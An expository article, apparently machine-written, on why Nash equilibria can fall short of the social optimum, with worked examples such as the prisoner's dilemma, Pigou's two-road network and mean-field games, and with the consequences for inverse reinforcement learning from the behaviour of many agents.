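# Why a Nash equilibrium need not maximise social welfare, and what this means for learning rewards from the behaviour of many agents

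## What are Nash equilibrium, social welfare and inverse learning?

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player in a game, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Economists, traffic engineers and computer scientists use it to predict what self-interested people or machines will do when each one's result depends on what the others do. Social welfare measures how well the players do together, usually as the sum of their payoffs. An equilibrium can have low social welfare because each player may be doing its best against the others while a different combination of strategies would leave all of them better off.

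Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer the rewards behind observed behaviour. When the behaviour comes from many agents who affect one another, such a method has to assume something about how they acted together, such as that they were in equilibrium or that they were maximising their joint welfare. The same behaviour points to different rewards under these two assumptions.

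### Games and equilibria

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that assigns every player a payoff for each combination of strategies. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defined equilibrium for such games. Players may choose a single "pure" strategy or a "mixed" strategy, which is a probability distribution over pure ones. With mixed strategies, the payoffs are expected values. Nash wrote that one combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first earns that player the highest expected payoff available against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a combination that counters itself. In modern terms, each player in a Nash equilibrium plays a best response, a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the other players' strategies.

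Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium. The proof maps each combination of strategies to the set of combinations that counter it, then uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some combination lies in its own set. Neither the definition nor the proof uses the group's total payoff.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The numbers here are from *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026). The police have arrested Ted and Jack for a crime they committed together, and question them separately. Payoffs are years in prison with a minus sign, and Ted's payoff is listed first.

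| | Jack confesses | Jack stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Ted confesses | −3, −3 | 0, −5 |
| Ted stays silent | −5, 0 | −1, −1 |

If Jack stays silent, Ted gets 0 by confessing and −1 by staying silent. If Jack confesses, Ted gets −3 by confessing and −5 by staying silent. Confessing is therefore Ted's best response to anything Jack does and, by symmetry, Jack's best response to anything Ted does. The only equilibrium is for both to confess, and each then serves three years. If both stayed silent, each would serve only one year, but this is not an equilibrium because either prisoner could avoid that year by confessing alone.

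Other games have several equilibria. In another of Guo and Laurière's examples, two players each name a fruit, apple or banana, and both receive 1 if the names match and 0 if they don't. Both naming apple is an equilibrium, and so is both naming banana. In a third, worse equilibrium, each player chooses by tossing a fair coin. Neither can gain by changing strategy, because either fruit earns 1/2 on average against a player who chooses this way. So even when the payoffs are known, we can't tell how well a group is doing just from knowing that it is in equilibrium.

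### Adding up payoffs

Social welfare is usually measured as the sum of the players' payoffs, or as the average in a large population. In the prisoners' table, the sums are −6 if both confess, −5 if only one does, and −2 if neither does. The social optimum is the joint behaviour with the highest sum, which here is for both to stay silent.

Adding the players' payoffs assumes that a unit of payoff to Ted counts for as much as a unit to Jack, an assumption that the definition of equilibrium does not need. Suppose someone multiplies all of Ted's payoffs by ten, on the ground that prison is ten times as bad for him. Ted's best responses do not change, and mutual confession is still the only equilibrium. But the sums become −33 when both confess, −5 when only Ted does, −50 when only Jack does and −11 when neither does. The social optimum is now for Ted to confess and go free while Jack serves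 five years. An observer could not learn which scale is right from any choice Ted makes in this game, so anyone who adds payoffs across people has to get the common scale from somewhere else. The sum also ignores how the players share the total. With the original payoffs, five years for Jack and none for Ted counts the same as two and a half years each.

Pareto efficiency is a weaker standard that does not require comparing one player's payoffs with another's. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Rescaling Ted's payoffs therefore doesn't change which outcomes are efficient. Mutual confession is not Pareto efficient, since both prisoners prefer mutual silence. The other three outcomes in the table are all efficient, including the two where only one prisoner confesses, and the criterion gives no reason to choose among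 them. Any outcome that maximises the sum of payoffs is Pareto efficient, because a change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise the sum. But a Pareto efficient outcome need not maximise the sum, and an equilibrium can be Pareto efficient while its total is far below the best available.

### Rewards over time, and the inverse problem

The prisoners choose once. Most behaviour worth learning from unfolds over time, and the standard model of a single agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, and receives a reward r(s, a). It then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. An optimal policy maximises the expected total reward

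J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1, shrinks rewards that come later. Games over time build on this model. As Guo and Laurière note, once the other players' policies are fixed, each player faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and in a Nash equilibrium every player's policy is optimal in the process that the others' policies create.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to help an apprentice acquire a skill from an expert's example, and a scientist find out what a natural system optimises. They also encountered a difficulty that has remained in the field since, which they called degeneracy. A large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. As a heuristic, they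 chose the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Linear programming can easily find such a reward, but it is not necessarily the true one.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives an extreme case of this ambiguity, in which a reward that is the same constant everywhere makes every action optimal and is therefore consistent with any behaviour. The paper then works out exactly what remains unknown for a slightly noisy agent, whose objective includes a bonus for randomness. Such an agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so the frequencies carry information about how much better one action is than another. This information is still not enough to determine the reward. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1), because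 the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. With ten states and three actions, for example, the reward consists of thirty numbers and the policy supplies only twenty, so ten remain free.

The free numbers correspond to how much the agent values being in each state, including everything that may follow from it. An action may be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and an observer cannot tell which from the policy alone. More data from the same setting won't remove this ambiguity, because the count of free numbers already assumes perfect knowledge of the policy. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can recover the reward, up to an added constant, by seeing the agent act on it under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. This matters for predicting behaviour after conditions change,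 because a wrong reward can fit behaviour under the old conditions perfectly.

With several players, the ambiguity is over the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour is an equilibrium. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out a further difficulty in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: a learner needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the policy depends on the reward, before it can infer anything. More data of any kind does not remove this difficulty. The usual assumption for a single agent is that it maximises its reward, perhaps with some noise, but for a group the assumption has to cover how the agents' aims relate to each other.

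### Very large populations

Games become hard to analyse as the number of players grows, because each player must account for all the others. Mean-field games, which Lasry and Lions and, independently, Huang and colleagues introduced in the mid-2000s, simplify the problem by taking the limit of infinitely many identical agents. Each agent responds to the distribution of the population over states, and no agent can shift that distribution alone. Guo and Laurière prove that if the population affects rewards continuously and does not affect transitions, an equilibrium policy of the infinite game is nearly an equilibrium for a large finite number of players. As that number grows, the amount a player could gain by switching to another policy based on time and its own state shrinks towards zero.

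In discrete time the ingredients are those of a Markov decision process with one addition, the population distribution μₜ, where μₜ(s) is the share of agents in state s at time t. The reward becomes r(s, a, μ) and the transition probability P(s′ | s, a, μ). In a model of a crowd, for instance, the state is a pedestrian's position, the action is a step in some direction, and the reward falls with the density of people at that position. If everyone uses the policy π, the distribution evolves by

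μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ μₜ(s) Σₐ πₜ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μₜ).

The formula splits the share of agents in each state according to the actions they choose, moves each part according to the transition probabilities, and adds up the parts that arrive at s′. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, write Φ(π) for the whole sequence of distributions that a policy π produces this way.

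An epidemic model used by Guo and Laurière illustrates the equation. Agents are either susceptible or infected, and each decides whether to go out or stay at home. A susceptible agent who goes out becomes infected with a probability proportional to the infected share of the population, while infected agents recover at a fixed rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 per cent of the population is infected, the infection probability is half the infected share, and 40 per cent of infected agents recover in each period. If all the susceptible agents go out, each has a 10 per cent risk of infection. Then 8 per cent of the population becomes infected and 8 per cent recovers, so the infected share stays at 20 per cent. If only half of them go out, 4 per cent of the population becomes infected and the share falls to 16 per cent. A single agent who stays at home eliminates its own risk but does not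 change the infected share, just as a single driver who avoids a congested road does not change the traffic there.

### Equilibrium and optimum side by side

Let J(μ, π) be the expected total reward of an agent who uses policy π while the population's distribution follows the sequence μ. The two arguments are separate because the agent may behave differently from everyone else. Both definitions that follow use J.

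| | Mean-field equilibrium (μ\*, π\*) | Social optimum (μ̄, π̄) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | π\* maximises J(μ\*, π) over π, with μ\* fixed | (μ̄, π̄) maximises J(μ, π) over all pairs with μ = Φ(π) |
| Consistency | μ\* = Φ(π\*) | μ̄ = Φ(π̄) |
| Who chooses | each agent, for itself | a planner, for everyone |

In both columns the policy produces the distribution, but only the planner takes this into account when choosing a policy. An agent in equilibrium compares policies while holding the population's distribution fixed, and that distribution matches the agent's policy only because all agents reason the same way. The planner lets the distribution change with each policy being compared. The planner's problem is called mean-field control, and its objective is social welfare, because J(Φ(π), π) is the average reward in a population that uses π. Averaging is less of a problem here than it was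 with Ted and Jack, because the model gives every agent the same reward function and so builds in the assumption of a common scale.

A population version of the prisoner's dilemma, from the survey *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2022), illustrates the difference. Each agent cooperates or defects once. If a share q of the population cooperates, a cooperator receives 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1 and a defector receives 4q. A defector receives 1 more whatever q is, so in the only equilibrium everyone defects and gets 0. The average reward is q(4q − 1) + (1 − q)4q = 3q, so a planner maximising it would set q = 1 and give everyone 3. This optimum is not an equilibrium, because a lone defector would get 4.

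This small game is also a counterexample to two remarks by Chen and colleagues, that a social optimum is a particular kind of equilibrium and that a unique equilibrium is also a social optimum. *On Imitation in Mean-Field Games* (Ramponi, He and colleagues, 2023) correctly states that an equilibrium policy may earn less than the best common policy, and that each agent may still gain by deviating from a socially optimal policy.

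An observer who can see what everyone in such a population does, but not their rewards, needs a behavioural model to infer those rewards. The table lists two, Nash equilibrium and social optimum. If the observed behaviour is an equilibrium but the observer assumes it is a social optimum, what will the observer conclude about the rewards?

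## Why does equilibrium play fall short of the best outcome for the group?

A Nash equilibrium can differ from the social optimum because a player's action can change the other players' payoffs, and the player has no reason of its own to take that effect into account. Economists call this effect an externality. The errors an observer makes by mistaking an equilibrium for a social optimum depend on how the two differ.

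### What each player leaves out

Suppose that each player i chooses a number aᵢ, and that every player's payoff varies smoothly with all of these numbers. In equilibrium, unless aᵢ is at the edge of its permitted range, a small change in it cannot raise player i's payoff uᵢ. The player's marginal payoff is therefore zero:

∂uᵢ/∂aᵢ = 0.

A planner maximising the sum of payoffs would adjust the same number until

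∂uᵢ/∂aᵢ + Σⱼ ∂uⱼ/∂aᵢ = 0,

where the sum runs over everyone except player i. This sum is the externality of a small increase in aᵢ. At an equilibrium the first term is already zero, so social welfare changes at a rate equal to the externality alone. If the externality is negative, welfare would rise if player i did a little less, and if it is positive, a little more. In the epidemic model, for example, an agent who stays at home makes infection less likely for everyone else, and agents who ignore this go out too much.

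Dubey (1983), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, gives an example with two players who each choose a number between 0 and 1. Each player has an ideal pair of numbers and loses the squared distance between that pair and the pair chosen. The players could be flatmates. Ann controls the heating and wants both the heating and the music at 0.2. Ben controls the music and wants both at 0.8. Ann sets the heating to 0.2 whatever Ben does, and Ben sets the music to 0.8 whatever Ann does, so the flat is cold and loud. Each gets −0.36 at this equilibrium, but would get −0.18 if the heating and the music were both at 0.5.

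If Ann now raises the heating from 0.2 to 0.21, she loses only 0.0001, because she starts from her best setting, where her payoff is flat. Ben gains 0.0119. A matching concession from Ben would leave both of them better off, but neither gains by conceding alone. Likewise, at any equilibrium where the first condition applies, a player who makes a small concession loses almost nothing, while the effect on the others is in proportion to the size of the concession.

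The argument is older than game theory. Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* that self-interest tends to equalise the private return on the last unit of resources put to each use, but that it tends to equalise the return to society only where the private and social returns are the same.

### The two-road network

The best-known example also comes from Pigou's book. *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) reports that the first edition, published in 1920, used a model of two roads to analyse industries with decreasing returns. Pigou drew the wrong conclusion from the model, but in the 1950s it became the starting point for the analysis of traffic congestion.

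In this version, many drivers travel from the same start to the same destination. Road A always takes 1 unit of time, say an hour. Road B takes 2x units when a share x of the drivers use it. A driver's payoff is the negative of their travel time.

| Share x on road B | Cost of road A | Cost of road B | Average cost | Total cost added by one more driver on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
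| 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 7/8 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3/4 | 1 | 3/2 | 11/8 | 3 |

In equilibrium, no driver can lower their cost by switching roads. If x is below 1/2, road B costs less, so drivers on road A would switch to it. If x is above 1/2, drivers on road B would switch to road A. The only equilibrium is x = 1/2, where both roads cost 1 and the average trip therefore costs 1. The drivers are no better off than if road B did not exist.

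A planner minimises the average cost,

C(x) = (1 − x) · 1 + x · 2x = 1 − x + 2x².

Its derivative, −1 + 4x, is zero at x = 1/4, where the average cost is 3/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. The ratio of the two averages, 8/7, is the price of anarchy in this network.

The term 4x is the total cost that one more driver on road B adds. Half of it is the driver's own cost, 2x, and the other half is the externality, the cost of slowing a share x of the population at a rate of 2. Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, gives the general rule for a road with cost c(x): the planner compares roads by c(x) + x·c′(x), while drivers compare them by c(x) alone. At the equilibrium, a driver who moved from road B to road A would have the same cost as before and would reduce the others' total cost by 1, but has no reason to move.

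The optimum is not an equilibrium either. At x = 1/4, the travel time on road B is only 1/2, so a driver on road A would save 1/2 by switching. The switch would also add 1/2 in total to the other drivers' travel times, so the group would gain nothing. *Network Traffic, Congestion, and Potential Games* (Wolitzky, 2022) derives the general result that, for any two roads in use at the optimum, the private benefit of switching equals the net externality. Without a toll or some other restraint, drivers will switch to road B until its share returns to 1/2.

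This happens even though nobody is worse off at the optimum than at the equilibrium. At the optimum, three-quarters of the drivers have a travel time of 1, the same as at equilibrium, and the rest have a travel time of 1/2. The drivers also had no better equilibrium to choose, because Roughgarden proves that in any network with infinitely many drivers, each a negligible share of the traffic, an equilibrium exists and all equilibria have the same total travel time.

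Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2023), in *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa*, define the "Price of Instability" as the most that a single agent can reduce its cost by departing from the planner's instructions at the optimum. Suppose that the planner assigns roads by lottery, with a one-in-four chance of road B. A driver who obeys has an expected cost of 7/8, while one who takes road B regardless has a cost of 1/2, so disobeying lowers the driver's cost by 3/8. If a tenth of the drivers ignore the lottery and take road B, the share on that road rises to 0.325 and its cost to 0.65. These drivers still do better than the obedient ones, whose expected cost rises to about 0.91. Once a third of the drivers ignore the lottery, the share on road B is back at 1/2, and every driver has a cost of 1.

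### Why a large population does not help

Externalities need not vanish in a very large population, even though no agent noticeably affects any other. Suppose that half of the drivers are on road B and one of them leaves. With 100 drivers in the network, each of the 49 others on road B saves 0.02, for a total of 0.98. With a million drivers, each of the 499,999 others saves only 0.000002, but together they save 0.999998. As the number of drivers N grows, the effect on each of the others shrinks like 1/N, while the number of drivers affected grows like N. The total approaches 1, which is as large as the driver's own cost.

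Huang, Sheu and Sun (2025), in *Mean field social optimization*, derive the same scaling for agents that move in continuous time under random shocks. When one agent briefly changes its action, each other agent's cost changes by an amount of order 1/(N − 1), and the sum over all N − 1 of them approaches a finite limit as N grows. They call this effect on the others the agent's "social impact", and an agent minimising the social cost must add it to its own cost.

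The social impact also appears in the equations for an infinite population. Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2018), in *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria*, compare the equations for a mean-field equilibrium with those for the planner's problem, and find that the planner's contain extra terms for the effect on others. In discrete time, when the population affects rewards but not transitions, the planner behaves as if the reward for taking action a in state s were

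r(s, a, μ) + Σ μ(s′) π(a′ | s′) ∂r(s′, a′, μ)/∂μ(s),

with the sum over all states s′ and actions a′. The first term is the agent's own reward. The second adds up what one more agent in state s does to the rewards of everybody else, wherever they are. In a crowd where a pedestrian's reward is minus the density at their position, both terms equal −μ(s). The planner counts crowding twice, once for the pedestrian and once for the people already standing there, just as it counts the cost of road B as 4x instead of 2x.

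Cardaliaguet and Rainer prove that in their model an equilibrium can be socially optimal only if the extra term is the same in every state and so gives the planner no reason to move anyone. They add that models rarely have the structure this requires.

### Bad equilibria and missed good ones

The prisoner's dilemma has the same cause as the congestion on road B. If Jack stays silent, Ted saves himself one year by confessing and costs Jack four. If Jack confesses, Ted saves himself two years and costs Jack three. Confessing always pays for Ted and always lowers the total, so the externality makes the only equilibrium a bad one. In the population version, an agent who switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 and raises the payoffs of the others by 4 altogether, a net gain of 3 that no agent has a reason to produce. (These equilibria are at the edge of what the players can do, so their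 marginal payoffs need not be zero. They would defect even more if they could.)

A group can also do badly even when a good equilibrium exists. In the stag hunt, two hunters each decide what to hunt without knowing the other's choice. If both hunt stag, they catch it and each get a payoff of 4. Either can catch a hare alone, for a payoff of 3, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium and also the social optimum, with a total of 8. But both hunting hare is an equilibrium too, with a total of 6, because a hunter who switched to stag alone would go from 3 to 0. Hunting stag is worth the risk only if the other hunter is at least 75 per cent likely to do the same. Two hunters who doubt each other can therefore end up with hares, although both would prefer to share the stag.

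The post *Inefficient Games* proposes calling games "inefficient" when no equilibrium is Pareto efficient, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and calling games such as the stag hunt "potentially inefficient". The two-road network is inefficient, like the prisoner's dilemma.

The two failures need different remedies. If every player cared about the group's total instead of its own payoff, Ted and Jack would both stay silent, since silence gives the higher total whatever the other does. Even if only one of them switched from confessing to silence, their total would rise from −6 to −5. The hunters could still get stuck on hares, because if only one of them switched to stag, their total would fall from 6 to 3. They would have to switch together to raise it. Huang and colleagues call a joint strategy "person-by-person optimal" if no agent can improve it for the team by changing only its own part. Every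 team optimum has this property, but a joint strategy can have it without being a team optimum, as when both hunters choose hare.

Correcting each player's incentives removes the externality but may leave a coordination problem. An observer who sees both players in a stag hunt catching hares cannot conclude that they prefer hares or that they do not care about each other's payoffs.

### How general is the problem?

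Examples alone don't show that inefficiency is typical, but a theorem in Dubey's 1986 journal article does so for games with smooth payoffs. The theorem assumes at least two players, payoff functions with continuous second derivatives, and strategy sets such as intervals, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. It applies to an "open and dense" set of such games. Dense means that every game has members of the set arbitrarily close to it, and open means that a small enough change in the payoffs does not take a game out of the set. Every game in the set has finitely many equilibria, and in any Pareto-efficient equilibrium at least one player is at a vertex (a corner or endpoint) of its strategy set.

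The proof works by counting equations. Away from the vertices and edges, setting each player's own marginal payoff to zero gives as many equations as unknowns, so the solutions are normally isolated points. Pareto efficiency adds at least one more equation but no more unknowns, so these points normally fail to satisfy it. With two players who each choose one number, the extra equation requires one of the two externalities to be zero. For Ann and Ben, this means wanting exactly the same temperature or exactly the same volume. If both wanted the heating at 0.2, Ben would get his ideal flat, and no change could help Ann without hurting him. If their preferred temperatures differed even slightly, the equilibrium would be inefficient.

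At a vertex, an efficient equilibrium can survive small changes. Suppose Ann and Ben would both like the heating below its lowest setting. Ann turns it down to 0, which is the best available setting for both of them even if their tastes differ slightly. The equilibrium is Pareto efficient because the flat is as close to Ben's ideal as it can get. But it is not socially optimal if Ann wants the music quieter, since turning the music down slightly would help her more than it would hurt Ben.

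The theorem also applies to finite games with mixed strategies, where the vertices are the pure strategies. An equilibrium in which every player randomises is therefore generically inefficient. The theorem does not cover equilibria in pure strategies, which can be inefficient, like mutual confession, or efficient, like the joint stag hunt.

Players who learn can settle permanently on mutual confession. This is consistent with a recent result by So and Ma (2025), which applies only to fully mixed equilibria. In *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, they study players who gradually adjust their strategies to improve their own payoffs, knowing nothing about the payoffs of others. They prove that if a fully mixed equilibrium has local uniform stability, which ensures that players who start nearby can learn it, then no nearby change of strategies would make all the players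 better off. The coin-tossing equilibrium of the fruit-naming game lacks this stability. As soon as one player starts to favour apple, naming apple gives the other a higher payoff, and both drift towards naming apple every time.

So and Ma's result for mixed equilibria also holds only after they remove the non-strategic terms, the parts of a player's payoff that the player's own action cannot change. These terms make the equilibria in Dubey's theorem inefficient. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. In equilibrium both choose at random and average zero. If a sponsor also pays each player 10 whenever the other shows heads, neither player can affect its own bonus, so both still choose at random and average 5. If both always showed heads, one would get 11 and the other 9.

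## How large is the gap, and when does it vanish?

Dubey's theorem shows that inefficiency is typical of games with smooth payoffs, but it does not quantify the loss. The usual measure is the price of anarchy, which is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable social cost. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. When a game has payoffs instead of costs, the optimum is the numerator, so a larger number still means a larger loss.

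| Game | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium | Optimum | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (total years) | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Two-road network (average cost) | 1 | 1 | 7/8 | 8/7 | 8/7 |
| Stag hunt (total payoff) | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4/3 | 1 |
| Fruit naming (total payoff) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A price of stability of 1 means the players could reach an optimum that none of them has a reason to leave, so their only problem is coordination.

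Both ratios change when the same constant is added to every driver's cost. If every driver in the two-road network must first spend an hour on a motorway, the average cost becomes 2 hours at the equilibrium and 15/8 hours at the optimum. The price of anarchy falls from 8/7 to 16/15, although the average loss per driver is still an eighth of an hour.

### Worst cases on the road

Suppose the travel time on each road e is affine in its traffic, cₑ(x) = aₑx + bₑ, with aₑ, bₑ ≥ 0. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that the price of anarchy is then at most 4/3, however large or complicated the network.

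A short later proof shows where the number comes from. Let fₑ be the traffic on road e at the equilibrium and f\*ₑ the traffic at the optimum, with total costs C and C\*. Freeze all travel times at their equilibrium values. Every driver is already on a fastest route at those times, so sending everyone along their optimal routes instead could not lower the total:

C ≤ Σₑ cₑ(fₑ) f\*ₑ.

The right-hand side differs from C\* only because it uses the equilibrium travel times. On each road the difference is aₑ(fₑ − f\*ₑ)f\*ₑ. The factors fₑ − f\*ₑ and f\*ₑ add up to fₑ, so their product is at most fₑ²/4. The difference is therefore at most a quarter of the total time drivers spend on that road at the equilibrium. Adding up the roads gives C ≤ C\* + C/4, so C ≤ (4/3)C\*.

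Two roads are enough to reach this bound. Suppose the travel time on road B is x instead of 2x. Road B is then never slower than road A, so at the equilibrium everyone takes it and the average travel time is 1. A planner would send half the drivers down each road, for an average of 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4.

Steeper delays make the loss larger. If road B costs x⁴, everyone still takes it and still has a cost of 1. But a planner who moved a third of the drivers to road A would cut the cost of road B to about 0.2 and the average to about 0.465, so the price of anarchy is about 2.15. This is the worst case for any network whose delays are polynomials of degree at most 4 with non-negative coefficients. Degree 4 is of practical interest because traffic engineers commonly use it to model delays. For degree d the worst case is

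1 / (1 − d(d + 1)^(−(d+1)/d)),

which grows without limit as d increases.

Under selfish routing, adding a road can also make everyone's trip longer, as Braess pointed out in 1968. Suppose that two routes lead from a town to the coast. Each consists of a narrow road, which takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, and a wide road, which always takes one hour. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. Drivers split evenly and each trip takes an hour and a half, which is also the best possible average. Then a shortcut opens between the midpoints of the two routes. It takes no time and lets drivers use both narrow roads. Since a narrow road never takes more than an hour, everyone now uses both, and the trip takes two hours. A driver who returned to one of the old routes would still need two hours. The best possible average remains an hour and a half, so the shortcut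 raises the price of anarchy from 1 to 4/3.

### Smoothness

The proof of the 4/3 bound uses the equilibrium only once, for the fact that no driver gains by switching to a route from the optimum. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, developed this idea into a general method. A game with costs Cᵢ and total cost C is (λ, μ)-smooth, with λ > 0 and μ < 1, if for any two joint strategies s and s\*

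Σᵢ Cᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s\*) + μC(s).

Each term on the left is player i's cost after switching alone from sᵢ to s\*ᵢ, while the others stay at s. If s is an equilibrium, no such switch lowers the player's cost, so the left-hand side is at least C(s). Taking s\* to be the optimum gives C(s) ≤ λC(s\*) + μC(s), so the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ). In the routing proof, λ was 1 and μ was 1/4.

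With finitely many drivers and affine delays, the method gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, for a bound of 5/2. The bound is higher because a driver who switches to a road slows it for themselves as well. If a road has n drivers under s and n\* under s\*, each of the n\* drivers may face n + 1 cars there, and the proof needs

n\*(n + 1) ≤ (5/3)n\*² + (1/3)n²,

which is true for all non-negative whole numbers.

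Four drivers and three towns, U, V and W, are enough to reach the ratio of 5/2. One-way roads run from U to V, from U to W, from V to W and from W to V, and each takes an hour per car using it. Roads from V and W back to U take no time. Two drivers start at U, one bound for V and the other for W. A third drives from V to W, and the fourth from W to V. If they all go direct, each needs one hour, or four in total. If they all go through the third town, the two who start at U need three hours each and the others two hours each, or ten in total. Yet no driver would save time by being the only one to go direct. Everyone going direct is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability here is 1. In a network with infinitely many drivers, by contrast, all equilibria have the same total travel time.

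A smoothness bound can hold even if the players never reach an equilibrium. Suppose they play the same game many times, and each does at least as well on average as they would have by always playing their part of the optimum. Averaging the inequality over the rounds then gives the same bound on the average cost. Simple learning rules can bring players close to this condition, even if their behaviour never converges.

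### Large populations over time

Carmona, Graves and Tan (2018), in *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games*, calculated the ratio for a mean-field game that has explicit solutions. An agent's state X, which could be its distance from a target, changes according to

dX = (b₁X + b̄₁x̄ + b₂α + b̄₂ᾱ) dt + σ dW,

where α is the agent's action, x̄ and ᾱ are the population's average state and action, and σ dW is random noise. While the game lasts, the agent pays

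½[qX² + q̄(X − sx̄)² + rα² + r̄(α − s̄ᾱ)²]

per unit of time, with a similar cost on its final state. It therefore wants to be near zero, near a fraction s of the average state, and to make little effort.

The planner and the selfish agents produce the same spread of states around the average. They differ only in how they steer the average itself, so there is no gap if it starts at zero. For any other start, and with b̄₁ = 0, Carmona, Graves and Tan prove that the price of anarchy is 1 exactly when

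λ[q + q̄(1 − s)] = q + q̄(1 − s)²

and the same equation holds for the final costs. Here λ is a ratio of coefficients, unrelated to the λ of smoothness, which equals 1 if agents do not interact through their actions. When b̄₁ is positive the condition is stricter still.

With λ = 1 the equation reduces to q̄s(1 − s) = 0. This condition comes from the externality. If the average state rises slightly while each agent's own state stays fixed, the average of ½q̄(X − sx̄)² changes at the rate −q̄s(1 − s)x̄. At s = 0 the agents do not care about the average. At s = 1 each agent wants to be at the average, and a small shift in it helps the agents on one side as much as it hurts those on the other. At s = 1/2 the effects do not cancel, and the equilibrium is inefficient.

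The losses can still be small. With s and s̄ at 1/2 and all other parameters at 1, the model's formulas give a price of anarchy of about 1.04, or about 1.03 if agents interact only through their states. Much of the cost in this example comes from noise, which adds the same amount at the equilibrium and at the social optimum. As the noise shrinks to zero, the 1.04 figure rises to about 1.15, although the difference in cost stays the same.

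The price of anarchy has no upper bound across the whole family of models. It grows without limit as b̄₁ increases, because the average state then affects every agent more strongly and no agent takes into account its own effect on that average. If effort is penalised extremely heavily, the price of anarchy approaches 1, since a planner could then do little more than the agents do.

Cardaliaguet and Rainer study the difference in cost instead of the ratio, in models where the cost of the crowd, F(x, m), is separate from the cost of moving. Here x is an agent's position and m the distribution of the population. Let δF/δm(y, m, x) be the rate at which the cost at position y changes when a little of the population moves to x. Averaging over everyone's position gives the externality of being at x,

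e(x, m) = ∫ δF/δm(y, m, x) m(dy).

The system has an efficient equilibrium from every starting distribution if and only if e(x, m) = 0 for all x and m, and any final cost satisfies the same condition. Since the definition of δF/δm sets its average over the population to zero, the condition means that moving an agent never changes the average cost of the others. The condition does not depend on the cost of moving.

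Ordinary models of crowds do not satisfy this condition. Suppose an agent at x bears a cost φ(x, y) from each agent at y. The condition then holds only if φ does not depend on y, in which case the agents do not affect one another. The condition also fails for a cost that is the same everywhere but varies with m, such as the cost of air pollution across a city. Each agent bears the cost of its own efforts to reduce the pollution but has no noticeable effect on the total.

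An efficient crowd cost must have the form

F(x, m) = 𝓕(m) + δ𝓕/δm(m, x),

where 𝓕(m) is the average cost. Each agent then pays the average plus its own marginal effect on it. In the example with φ, this means that an agent pays for the cost it bears and the cost it imposes, minus a refund that is the same for everyone. It amounts to a toll whose proceeds go back to the population in equal shares.

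When the condition fails, Cardaliaguet and Rainer bound the loss by the size of the externality along the equilibrium. Let E be the square root of the integral of e² over time and space. If there is no final cost and the average crowd cost is convex in m, then, leaving aside a short initial period in the lower bound,

cE⁴ ≤ equilibrium cost − optimal cost ≤ C′E.

The constants c and C′ depend on the model. The bounds imply that the gap is small when the externality is small, but the range between them is wide. If both constants were 1 and E were 0.1, the loss could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1.

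### Games without a gap

An equilibrium can be optimal even though players affect one another, provided that the externality gives the planner no reason to change their choices. Suppose that the travel time is x on one road and 2x on another, where x is the share of drivers on that road. In equilibrium, two-thirds of drivers take the first road and one-third take the second, and the travel time on both is 2/3. To minimise total travel time, the planner equalises the amount that an extra driver adds to it on each road, which is 2x on the first and 4x on the second. Both amounts are twice the road's travel time, so the planner chooses the same split.

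If all players receive the same payoff, the optimum is always an equilibrium, because a deviation that helped one player would help them all. The price of stability is therefore 1. The price of anarchy can be higher, as in the fruit-naming game, where it is 2.

In a constant-sum game, such as matching pennies without the sponsor, every outcome has the same total payoff. Every outcome is therefore a social optimum, including every equilibrium. The fixed total does not determine how well each player does.

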